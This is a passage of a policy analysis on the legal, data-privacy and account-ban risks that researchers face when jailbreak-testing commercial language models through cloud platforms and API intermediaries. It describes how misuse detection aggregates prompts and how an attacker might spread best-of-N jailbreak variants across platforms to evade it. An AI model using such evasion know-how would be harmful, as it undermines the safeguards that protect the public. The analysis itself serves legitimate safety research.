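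A better classifier would not help researchers much. Even if it stopped flagging ordinary customers, researchers would hold only 180 of the 1,980 flagged accounts (9%), and the company still couldn't tell which accounts were theirs. The register supplies information that the prompts don't contain. It leaves 126 accounts, few enough for a person to check by hand, and most of them belong to researchers.

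This depends on how carefully the company checks applicants. If 1,000 abusers got onto the register instead of 20, researchers would be only 11% of the flagged accounts on it. The register also hurts the 80 researchers who stay off it. Researchers' share of the unregistered flagged accounts falls from 6% to 2.5%, so a reviewer has even more reason to assume that those 80 are abusers.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a register of this kind as part of a broader protection from bans. Researchers would submit a form listing their API key, affiliation, sensitive topics and timeline, and the company would check flagged accounts against these forms. This check works less well when researchers use an intermediary. If a researcher registers a key with OpenAI but sends the prompts through OpenRouter's account, OpenAI can't match the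 prompts to the registered key and may treat the researcher as unregistered.

### How far a ban reaches

The smallest possible sanction is disabling a single API key without affecting the rest of the account. None of the four guides mentions this sanction, but a university that notices the problem first can disable the key.

A more severe penalty, which AWS and OpenRouter both mention, is losing access to one model. This may end a study of that model, but the researcher can carry on with other models. A suspension from all of Bedrock or Azure OpenAI would also stop unrelated work, such as a colleague's project that uses Claude to transcribe old letters.

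Google's wording is broader still, because "Google Cloud services" can include storage, databases and rented computers. In the worst case, one lab's jailbreak study could cut off another lab at the same university from its genetics data. Google would presumably hesitate to do that to a large university. But running red teaming in a separate project would not necessarily prevent it, because the sanction applies to the customer's access, not to a project.

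Some customers say that developers already ban whole organizations. BestHub reports a founder's claim that Anthropic suspends every account in an organization after a violation signal from any one of them, without giving administrators time to fix the problem. This is one side of a dispute, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's general practice, but it shows why a university's IT office might object to red teaming on a shared account even if the researcher accepts the risk.

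A ban on an intermediary affects the most people. A router normally sends its users' requests to a developer's models through its own account, so if too much of that traffic looks abusive, the developer can ban the account and cut off thousands of people at once.

### Why an intermediary may ban first

This last possibility gives a small intermediary a strong reason to drop a suspicious customer before asking questions. Bruckner's audit cost $34.44. An intermediary charging OpenRouter's 5.5% fee would earn about $1.89 from it, which would pay an employee for only a few minutes of reading an appeal.

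Write $g$ for what the intermediary gains by keeping a flagged customer, $L$ for what it would lose if the developer cut it off, and $p$ for the chance that keeping this customer leads to that. If money were all that mattered, the intermediary would ban whenever

$$pL > g.$$

If $g$ is $1.89 and the hypothetical loss is $1 million, a ban is financially worthwhile once $p$ exceeds about one in 530,000. Slight doubt about how the developer will react is therefore enough reason for the intermediary to ban a researcher, even one it doesn't believe is malicious.

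Several things weaken this incentive. A wrongful ban can harm the developer more than losing the fee does, especially if the researcher writes about it. Developers would also hesitate to cut off AWS or Microsoft, which bring them many customers, so a large cloud platform is less likely to be cut off than a router. A large customer also brings in enough money to justify an employee's time, unlike a $34 customer.

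Developers, by contrast, can lose revenue by enforcing their rules strictly. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated in a securities filing that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is a reason to doubt that developers ban people lightly, but it offers little reassurance to an individual academic, whose spending would be too small to noticeably affect such a figure.

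The argument about intermediaries is based on their fees and contracts, not on observed bans. If it is right, small intermediaries will be quicker to ban accounts than large ones, but nobody outside these companies has the data to check this.

### Suspensions on record

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and they considered Midjourney, which makes an image generator, to have done so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They also reported that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly, so even then researchers faced unpredictable enforcement rather than constant bans.

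The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, who showed that Midjourney would produce images nearly identical to copyrighted ones. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or justification. Southen told VentureBeat that the first ban came within eight hours of the investigation and the posting of its results, and that three bans had cost nearly $300 in total.

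Tim Boucher, a trust and safety researcher, had a similar experience with an image generator from a company Boucher does not name. In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, Boucher describes finding that the system reliably produced non-consensual nude images despite the company's rules. The company had no private channel for reporting such flaws, so Boucher published the finding. Two weeks later, a journalist reproduced it and wrote an article, and the company immediately suspended Boucher's account without explanation or any possibility of appeal.

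After the ban, a second journalist found that the flaw was still there. Boucher was one of the people most likely to notice a fix, but could not check for one because opening a new account to get around the suspension might have created legal liability.

Both bans came soon after publicity. Boucher's account stayed open during the testing and for two weeks after a public write-up, and the company banned it only after the press article. The timing suggests that embarrassment, or at least attention, mattered more than an automated flag, although neither company's side is available. The bans are therefore poor examples of the step-by-step process that AWS and Microsoft describe. They also took place on the companies' own services, without an intermediary.

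Reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern customers other than safety testers on cloud platforms or routers, such as the biologists whom Anthropic blocked and the founder who complained about losing a whole organization's accounts. Such testers may well have been banned without anyone making it public.

The scale of enforcement has changed. Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026) give totals for the two halves of 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the next set of totals in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026).

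| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and appeals became about three times as likely to succeed. Appeals amounted to less than 4% of bans in the latest period, and people who run hundreds of throwaway accounts for fraud have little reason to appeal. The low success rate of appeals therefore can't support 新智元's claim that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent users than miss one abuser. But some innocent users give up or never learn that they can appeal, so the 42,000 overturned bans are probably only some of the mistakes. Anthropic does not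 count researchers separately, and none of the four intermediaries' guides includes comparable numbers.

The record almost certainly understates how many researchers lose access. A banned researcher may keep quiet to protect a relationship with the company. Most of the cases that Longpre and colleagues knew of remain anonymous, and they warn that their sample leaves out people who never started testing because they feared the consequences. But the published cases probably make a typical ban look harsher than it is, because a researcher who gets a polite email, explains the project and regains access the same day has nothing newsworthy to tell a journalist.

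### The case for strict enforcement

Companies have good reason to act quickly against accounts that look abusive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described banning a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. The scammers prompted ChatGPT themselves and also used an automated chatbot. Banning the accounts took the tool away from them, while a model that refused an occasional message would have just slowed them down.

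*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike on attackers who use older open models such as DeepSeek's. Loui said that when the model refuses, they can start a new session and try again. Refusals have no lasting effect when nobody links a user's sessions. A company that hosts a model can link them through the user's account and enforce its rules there. If it exempted anyone who mentioned research, it would also exempt attackers who did so.

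A platform that sees traffic from a red-teaming tool can't assume that a security team is running it. On 24 November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers relied on software "originally designed for red teaming", which can search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human direction. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the tool attracting most attention was Artex, which was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission the month before.

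Illicit resale makes enforcement even harder. The NCSC officials attributed the low cost of the attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller's account mixes prompts from many customers whom the developer can't identify, so the developer can't ban only the attacker. In practice, it has to either close the account or tolerate everything that comes through it.

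Researchers also use unauthorized resellers. Zhang and colleagues traced some papers to shadow APIs. The NCSC did not name any resellers, so there is no evidence that hackers used the same ones as researchers. Even so, a researcher who buys from an unauthorized reseller is using the kind of access that developers have most reason to cut off, and has no standing to complain to the developer when that happens.

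The NCSC's warning gives only limited support for bans. The agency mentioned open models alongside resellers but didn't say how many attacks involved each, and closing accounts doesn't stop attackers from running an open model on their own computers. The officials also stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, nearly all of which ordinary security practice would have dealt with.

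Speed is the better argument for suspending an account before asking for an explanation. Loui described an attack on an Argentine healthcare organization in which the AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes of getting its instructions. A platform that emailed such a customer and waited three days for a reply would act far too late. This is a strong reason to suspend first when traffic looks like a live attack on someone else's systems, but a weaker one when the customer is only collecting a model's refusals, because no outside victim is at risk.

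It also doesn't justify silence after the account is closed. Sayash Kapoor, one of the safe harbor paper's lead authors, accepted that companies may have good reasons to ban some uses, but objected to terms that treat a malicious user and a safety researcher alike. A company can treat the two alike in the first hour without doing so permanently. It can suspend an account within minutes, then tell the owner the next day which prompts caused the suspension and have a person read the reply.

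## Who keeps and reads a researcher's prompts

A company can tell a suspended researcher which prompts led to the suspension only if it kept them. A developer, a court or the police can also use those records to see what the researcher was working on, sometimes months before the paper comes out.

### Five things that can happen to a prompt

When a researcher sends Claude a jailbreak prompt through a cloud platform, whether it stays private depends on five events. Retention means a company saves the prompt after answering it. Automated scanning means software checks it for signs of abuse, and human review means an employee reads it. Provider data sharing means the platform passes it to Claude's developer. Compelled disclosure means a court, the police or a reporting law makes a company hand it over.

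Most of these can occur without the others. Scanning can happen even under zero data retention, and a platform can store a prompt for a month without anyone reading it. Human review almost always requires retention, because people don't read prompts the moment they arrive. Compelled disclosure also requires retention, although a court can order a company to start saving text that it would normally delete.

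A researcher therefore has to check separately who stores the prompts, who can read them, and whether the developer receives them. A platform that promises not to share prompts with the developer may still let its own employees read them. Even when a customer has a zero-retention arrangement, Anthropic may keep prompts and replies for up to two years if its automated systems flag a chat, according to its *API and data retention*. A hospital that uses Claude to summarize discharge letters will rarely trigger this exception, but someone who sends 500 jailbreak prompts probably will, so zero retention is least dependable for people who test safeguards.

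### How the rules for Claude Fable 5 changed on Bedrock

Until June 2026, researchers who used Claude on Amazon Bedrock could assume that Anthropic never saw their prompts. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* explains that the data for every earlier model stayed inside AWS, which helped Bedrock pass many organizations' legal and security reviews.

That ended on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. To use it on Bedrock, customers had to choose a setting called provider_data_share, which let AWS keep their prompts and outputs and pass them to Anthropic. InfoQ found that the model accepted no other setting. In its launch post, AWS said that Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review, and warned that "your data will leave AWS's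 data and security boundary."

One API call could change the setting for a whole account. Chris Farris of the security firm Securosis objected that anyone with a suitable key could make that call before the organization's security team had heard of the feature. If one university lab switched the setting on, another lab on the same account could use Fable 5 without having agreed to the sharing. Administrators could block the change with an access policy, but according to Farris, AWS published the instructions only after the launch.

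AWS and Anthropic also described the arrangement differently. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* stated that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. Farris suggested that both accounts could be true if AWS stored the files and Anthropic's reviewers read them there. For a safety researcher, that would still amount to sharing, because the company under study could read the results.

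The arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and asked AWS to do the same. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a possible way to jailbreak Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, a problem Anthropic described as narrow. Anyone studying those safeguards lost access to the model.

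Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls (Fortune, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 returned to the platforms Anthropic controls on 1 July. Its return to Bedrock may have taken slightly longer. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) reports that a check of Mantle, one of Bedrock's two endpoints, did not find the model in any region on 1 July. The model was available there on 5 July and still required provider_data_share.

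The rule had changed by 1 September, when Fable 5.1 came out. The new model required a setting called aws_review, according to AWS's announcement, reposted in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. With this setting, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its employees may review them, but it does not pass them to Anthropic. By October, AWS's *Data retention* applied the same setting to Fable 5, so that model must have moved to it after 5 July. By 23 November, the updated *Data retention* applied it to Fable 5.2 as well.

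AWS now states that Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today". Because that statement covers only the present, Anthropic may have received prompts in June and July, and a researcher who tested Fable 5 on Bedrock then should assume that it did. Accounts still set to provider_data_share continue to work, and AWS treats them the same as accounts set to aws_review. But the old setting keeps in place a permission that AWS could use if its policy changed again, so a researcher has good reason to switch to aws_review.

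Claude Opus 4.8 permits zero retention, so AWS does not store its traffic whatever setting the account uses. A study that can use Opus 4.8 instead of Fable therefore avoids having its text stored by AWS. Researchers who need Fable can apply aws_review to a single project instead of the whole account. They should also check where Bedrock runs the model. If cross-region inference is on, Bedrock sends each request to whichever region has capacity, and AWS stores the text there. That region may not be the one named in an ethics application.

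AWS is less clear about how much its employees may read. In its guide to abuse detection, AWS limits any human review of Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic to prompts that a classifier has flagged, but in its retention guide it reserves the right to review any request to these models. A classifier will probably flag jailbreak prompts anyway, so the difference matters more to a colleague doing ordinary work with patient interviews.

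### The rules at Google and Microsoft

For most models, Google keeps prompts only when its classifiers find something suspicious. It may then store them for up to 90 days. Customers can apply to opt out, and those with a negotiated Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. A researcher at a large university may already be exempt without knowing it.

Google logs all traffic to Fable and Mythos. Google Cloud stated in August 2026 that it keeps these logs for up to 30 days and that customers may not be able to opt out. Someone with authority to bind the organization has to accept an addendum once for each project. To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the customer also had to turn on sharing of the logged data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

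Anthropic's documentation of 4 December 2026, by contrast, says that data retained on Google's platform stays in Google's environment. Google may have changed its rule after August, as AWS had by September. Or the two companies may be describing the arrangement Farris suspected on Bedrock, where the files stay in the cloud provider's environment and Anthropic reads them. A researcher who needs to keep findings from Anthropic should get a written answer on this from Google before using Fable on its platform.

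Google also sells a version of Claude that Anthropic manages. Anthropic is the data processor for that version and applies the same retention policy as on its own API. Anthropic also handles the data for both versions of Claude in Microsoft Foundry, which matters to researchers who choose Foundry because their university trusts Microsoft. A customer with zero retention on Foundry needs a separate Azure subscription to use the Fable models.

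Microsoft's rules for Azure OpenAI are closer to Google's ordinary ones. Under its 2025 documentation, Microsoft may store flagged prompts and replies for up to 30 days so that its employees can review them, and it does not give OpenAI access to customers' prompts. Customers can apply for modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing their prompts for abuse monitoring, so its employees can't review them. The exemption was designed for organizations with sensitive data, such as banks and hospitals. A safety researcher could argue that unpublished findings are also sensitive, but Microsoft might be reluctant to exempt someone who plans to send jailbreak prompts.

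### What disclosure costs a researcher

Sharing prompts gives the company under study an early view of the findings. A developer that reads the logs could fix a weakness and publicly describe it as solved before the researcher has finished measuring it. An early fix may benefit the public by giving criminals less time to find the same weakness, and most researchers mean to report what they find anyway. But the researcher loses control over the timing and the chance to describe the problem first.

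Anthropic's internal rules reduce this risk. By default, none of its employees can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when Anthropic's systems flag content for potential harm, and Anthropic logs each access. These rules keep product teams from browsing a rival's business plans, but they protect jailbreak studies less, because a study's most important prompts are also the most likely to be flagged.

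Eligible customers can ask to see a record of this access. But Anthropic's *Access Transparency* excludes Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, so researchers using those services have to rely on whatever the cloud company offers.

A second cost is that the safeguards may change in the middle of an experiment. Suppose a jailbreak works on 60% of attempts, and a researcher plans 1,000 attempts over two weeks. Halfway through, the developer updates a classifier in response to the logs, and the rate falls to 10%. The paper would report

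$$\frac{500 \times 0.60 + 500 \times 0.10}{1{,}000} = 35\%,$$

which was not the true rate on any day of the study. The distortion could be worse in a comparison. If the researcher had tried one technique in the first week and another in the second, the first would look six times as effective even if the two were equally good.

Developers update safeguards for many reasons, so an outsider who notices a sudden drop usually can't tell whether the study caused it. Researchers can at least detect the change by sending the same small set of prompts every day and recording the date when the results shift. They can also test the techniques in random order, so an update affects all of them alike.

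A company that promises not to train on customers' data could still use a researcher's prompts to adjust a filter, because it could do so without training a model. Anthropic's general commitment, for example, is not to use retained data for model training without permission.

The third problem affects people other than the researcher. A hospital might test whether Claude gives safe advice by using messages from real patients, who signed a consent form promising that only the research team would read them. If a platform keeps the messages and lets its employees review them, that promise is false. If the platform also shares them with the developer, the developer's employees may read them too. US health-privacy law generally requires a contract called a business associate agreement before a company handles patients' records for a hospital. InfoQ quoted a commenter whose organization had such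 an agreement with AWS but did not know whether it could get one with Anthropic for data shared through Bedrock.

A researcher testing safeguards can often invent patients instead of using real ones, or run the jailbreaks separately from the part of the study that uses real messages. Either approach protects the participants but doesn't keep the findings private.

### Whether catching misuse requires sharing

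Anthropic says it keeps prompts because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording a prompt slightly, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version works. Each variation may look fairly innocent on its own.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why memory helps. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each of the attacker's prompts is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary customer. If the prompts count as independent evidence, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker after $n$ of them are

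$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 1.5^{n}.$$

After one prompt the chance is about one in 6,700, which is too low for any sensible company to act on. After 30 prompts it is about 95%, but a system that stores nothing between prompts stays at about one in 6,700. Variations of a single prompt are not really independent, so the evidence would build up more slowly in practice, but the system would still need to store some information from earlier prompts.

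A company could delete the prompts and keep only a running score for each account, which would be enough for attacks that its classifiers already recognize. The text is more useful when an attack is new and the classifiers haven't been trained to score it, or when a person needs to check whether a score was fair. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that sophisticated misuse can be spread over several sessions and accounts, so the system has to compare prompts across them. This is a good reason to store prompts for a limited time.

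The case for sharing a researcher's prompts with the developer is much weaker. Under aws_review, AWS stores the prompts, runs the checks and does any human review itself, and Anthropic accepts this as a condition of access. Anthropic therefore no longer treats receiving the prompts as essential, at least on Bedrock.

The best remaining argument for sharing prompts is that attackers can use several platforms at once. Someone could send a third of the variations of an attack through Bedrock, a third through Google and a third through Anthropic's API. Each company would see only its own part, and only a company with access to all three could put them together. The platforms could reduce this gap by exchanging warnings about known attacks instead of customers' full logs, though that would work less well for an attack nobody had noticed yet. Sharing would also give the developer examples of new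 jailbreaks to defend against. These benefits could justify sharing flagged prompts rather than everything a customer sends.

### Logs in the customer's own storage

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) lets the customer hold the prompts. Anthropic announced it on 1 September 2026, after complaints from companies in regulated industries, and developed it with more than 100 customers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported the start of a public beta on 25 November.

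Under EFS, prompts and outputs go into the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer sets the access rules and can encrypt the data with its own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of a stolen password. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversation in its own storage. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read the conversations, and neither company uses them to train models or classifiers.

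On Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and all the data stays in its environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry was not yet available in late November.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Eligible customers did get zero retention, but only temporarily, through 31 December 2026 according to AWS. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) distinguishes where a mandatory copy is stored from whether one is required. EFS changes where the copy is stored and who can read it, but someone still has to store it.

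Anthropic decides who qualifies. Organizations fill in a form, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that completing it does not guarantee access and lists no criteria. In October AWS told Bedrock customers to ask Anthropic about zero retention, and by late November it was telling them to ask their AWS account team or AWS Support. The customers Anthropic names as partners are mostly banks, technology companies and other large firms. A university might qualify through its central IT office, but a researcher with a personal account and a $34 bill is unlikely to.

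This has a reason beyond commercial favoritism. EFS sends its warnings to the customer and trusts the customer to act on them. That works at a bank, where the security team can investigate an employee, but a lone attacker would receive the warnings about their own attack and ignore them. An independent researcher with a one-person account looks the same as that attacker from the outside, so Anthropic would need another way to establish trust. Review by AWS is a more plausible compromise for such customers, because AWS would hold the logs and is neither the suspect nor the developer under study.

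Even at a university that qualifies, EFS would not keep a red-teaming study entirely private, because the university's security staff would get the warnings and could read the prompts. It would be wise for the researcher to tell them about the study first. This is still better than having the developer read the prompts. Researchers who want looser safeguards may also have to accept retention, since Anthropic's verified-access program for cybersecurity work requires it.

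The table compares the routes. Someone using a router should look up the host that ran the prompt and add whatever the router itself keeps.

| Route | Date of the rule | Text stored | People who may read it | Does the developer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on Bedrock | June and early July 2026 | All traffic, 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers | Yes, according to AWS |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | 23 November 2026 | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS employees | No |
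| Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | 23 November 2026 | None | Nobody | No |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Fall 2026 | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | None named, as the checks are automated | No |
| Fable models on Anthropic's API or Claude Platform on AWS | 4 December 2026 | All traffic, 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Yes |
| Fable models in Microsoft Foundry | 4 December 2026 | All traffic, 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Yes |
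| Fable 5 on Google's Agent Platform | August 2026 | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google employees, if flagged | Yes, according to Google; Anthropic's December documentation suggests otherwise |
| Most other models on Google's Agent Platform | August 2026 | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google employees | No requirement to share |
| Azure OpenAI | 2025 | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days, unless exempt | Microsoft employees | No |
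| Fable models with EFS | 25 November 2026 | Monitored traffic, in the customer's storage | The customer's staff | No |

The entries describe normal operation. But Anthropic may keep flagged text for longer, and AWS may store an image that it suspects shows child abuse, even when zero retention is available for the model.

### Courts and the police

A court can ask for any log that a company keeps. The best-known example comes from the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and deleted chats might have contained evidence.

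The order overrode OpenAI's usual practice of deleting such data within about 30 days. It covered consumer chats that users had deleted and the traffic of many API customers. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. Researchers who relied on scheduled deletion therefore lost that protection, but zero data retention still protected those who had it. OpenAI no longer had to save new logs after 26 September 2025, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the case.

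In a separate order on 7 November 2025, Wang told OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Preserving the logs had not by itself given anyone outside OpenAI access to them. OpenAI had proposed searching the sample itself and handing over only the relevant conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections and upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

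De-identification would only partly protect a safety researcher, because it removes names and similar details but would leave the text of an unpublished jailbreak readable. The court's confidentiality rules limit what the publishers' lawyers and experts can do with that text. The sample came from consumer ChatGPT rather than the API, so it would have excluded most tests run through intermediaries.

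Using an intermediary adds another company that might receive such an order. If a researcher sends GPT-4 a prompt through OpenRouter and the prompt runs on Azure, a court could in principle demand any data that either OpenRouter or Microsoft has stored.

Storing the data abroad may not keep it from American authorities. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, they can require a company under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the servers are in another country. Farris gave this as a reason for European customers to worry about Anthropic receiving their Bedrock prompts. Moving to aws_review does not remove that worry, because AWS is also an American company. With EFS, a university holds the logs, so a court may send its order to the university instead. At least the university's lawyers would then know about the demand and could contest it.

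US law requires online service providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it, without a court order, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. The law does not require providers to search for the material, but many do. Since 2024, providers have had to preserve the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days.

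On Bedrock, automated checks look for such material in images that customers send or models produce. If they find a possible match, AWS may block the request, store the image and have someone review it. AWS may then report it to NCMEC or another authority, such as the police. All of this can happen to a single prompt within a short time, even on an account with zero retention.

AWS describes these checks only for images, so they would not normally catch a text-only study like the one by Kowal and colleagues, which asked models to argue for child sexual abuse. Researchers who test whether a model will produce images of such abuse face a much greater legal risk, because the reporting duty has no exception for research and the criminal law on possessing such images also applies to researchers.

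## Legal exposure without permission

The prompts a company keeps can become evidence against the researcher who sent them. A legal case can harm the researcher much more than losing an account to a ban, and how much harm it does depends on the kind of law involved.

Normally, only the other party to a contract can sue a researcher for breaching it. Civil liability under a statute doesn't require a contract, so a company the researcher never dealt with may also be able to sue. Prosecutors bring criminal cases, which can end in a fine or prison. Breaking a usage policy is not in itself a crime, but a researcher who has committed no crime can still owe money.

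### What a broken contract can cost

Suppose a researcher sends 500 jailbreak prompts to Claude on Bedrock without Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic enforces its contract. Damages for breach are meant to compensate for a loss rather than punish. The researcher paid for every prompt, so Anthropic's loss might be a few hours of an employee's time.

AWS's published Bedrock agreement limits the claim further. It excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits and goodwill, and caps the rest at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A researcher who spent $200 on Claude in that period would owe Anthropic at most $200, while a university that spent $400,000 could owe up to that amount. The agreement also forbids anyone to accept it for an organization without the authority to do so. If a student accepts it on a lab's account, that could lead to a second dispute, over whether it binds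 the university or the student.

Anthropic would usually have to bring its claim to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. The two sides first try to settle informally for 45 days. After that, either can take the dispute to arbitration in San Francisco, or in Dublin if the customer lives in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Arbitration is usually private and sets no precedent, so one researcher's win would do little to help the next. The privacy also makes the lack of published rulings on jailbreak studies weaker evidence that companies never bring claims over them.

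Either side can still ask a court for equitable relief, such as an order to stop the tests. For a researcher halfway through a study, such an order may be a bigger threat than damages. A researcher who thinks a suspension was wrong has much less recourse, because the agreement frees Anthropic from liability for losses it causes.

The largest financial risk is the indemnity, which requires the customer to defend Anthropic against third-party claims that relate to the customer's prompts or to use that violates the usage policy, and to pay any resulting judgment. The liability cap does not apply to this duty.

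Suppose the researcher gets Claude to invent a criminal record for a real town councillor and prints it in a paper as an example. The councillor sues Anthropic for defamation and wins $50,000, and Anthropic's defense costs $150,000. The researcher would owe $200,000, a thousand times the $200 cap.

Permission to test would not remove this risk completely. The indemnity covers claims about the customer's prompts whether or not the use was forbidden. If a researcher with Anthropic's written consent sends real patients' messages and a patient sues Anthropic, the researcher may still have to pay. It would be sensible to ask Anthropic to waive the indemnity in its consent letter, though it might well refuse.

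The duty to indemnify does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of the agreement. The customer controls the defense and chooses the lawyers. Some US state universities can't legally promise an indemnity, so their researchers have good reason to show the agreement to the contracts office.

Anthropic similarly promises to defend its customers against claims that their paid use of Claude infringes intellectual property, but only if that use follows the terms. An unauthorized tester would probably lose this protection. For example, a researcher who used forbidden methods to test whether Claude reproduces song lyrics could have to defend against a music publisher's claim without Anthropic's help. AWS could also bring a separate claim over the same test.

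In the best-known contract suit against outside researchers, X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, after the nonprofit published reports on hate speech on the social network X. X alleged that the group had collected posts in breach of its terms, and sought tens of millions of dollars for the advertisers it had lost. The group got part of the data through an intermediary, the analytics firm Brandwatch, using a customer's login. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was really trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

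This decision is encouraging for AI researchers, because the loss a developer would care about most is also likely to come from publishing the results. But it comes from one trial court and relied partly on a California law that protects speech on public issues. Other states' laws may offer less protection.

### Computer misuse in the United States

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information from practically any computer on the internet by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or exceeding "authorized access". People exceed authorized access when they have permission to use a computer and use that permission to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Victims can also sue, but usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

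For years, courts disagreed about whether someone could exceed authorized access by breaking the owner's rules of use. The Supreme Court settled most of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but only for police work.

In Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Van Buren had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Someone who obtains information from a permitted part for a bad reason does not exceed authorized access. The majority called this test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". It worried that the government's reading would criminalize ordinary rule-breaking, such as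 reading the news on a work computer.

Under *Van Buren*, a ban on using Claude for jailbreak research looks like a limit on purpose rather than access, because the same endpoint is open to the researcher and to a colleague who uses Claude to transcribe letters. But the Court expressly left open whether limits on access must be technical or can also come from a contract.

A prosecutor could answer that a safeguard is a technical barrier to access. On that view, if a classifier blocks instructions for making a nerve agent, a jailbreak that gets them would bypass the barrier. Pointing out that the classifier is easy to fool would not help the researcher, because guessing a weak password is still unauthorized access.

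The better argument, at least for an ordinary jailbreak, is that the gate does not close off any stored material. The model composes each reply when asked, using the same weights that produce its permitted replies, on a computer the customer is paying to use. The model may also refuse a prompt and then answer the same prompt an hour later, so a criminal law that depended on whether the model refused would give people no fair warning of what it forbids.

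This argument is weaker for some other kinds of red teaming. A hidden system prompt is stored information that its owner meant to keep from the customer, and another user's conversation is a much clearer example of such information. A researcher who gets an AI agent to run commands on the host's own servers has entered a part of the computer that was never open to customers. Someone who calls all of these "jailbreaking" may not notice when a study moves from a legally fairly safe activity to a legally dangerous one.

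In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job websites for discrimination by opening accounts under false names, which the sites' terms of service prohibited. A federal judge in Washington, D.C. held that breaking the terms in this way would not violate the CFAA. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but *Van Buren* has since strengthened its reasoning.

Legal risk rises after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. Users' permission to access their accounts was no longer enough. By analogy, a researcher who opens a new account after a suspension may be at greater legal risk than one who sends thousands of jailbreaks from an account in good standing. A letter telling the researcher personally to stay away would increase that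 risk more than an automated notice closing one account.

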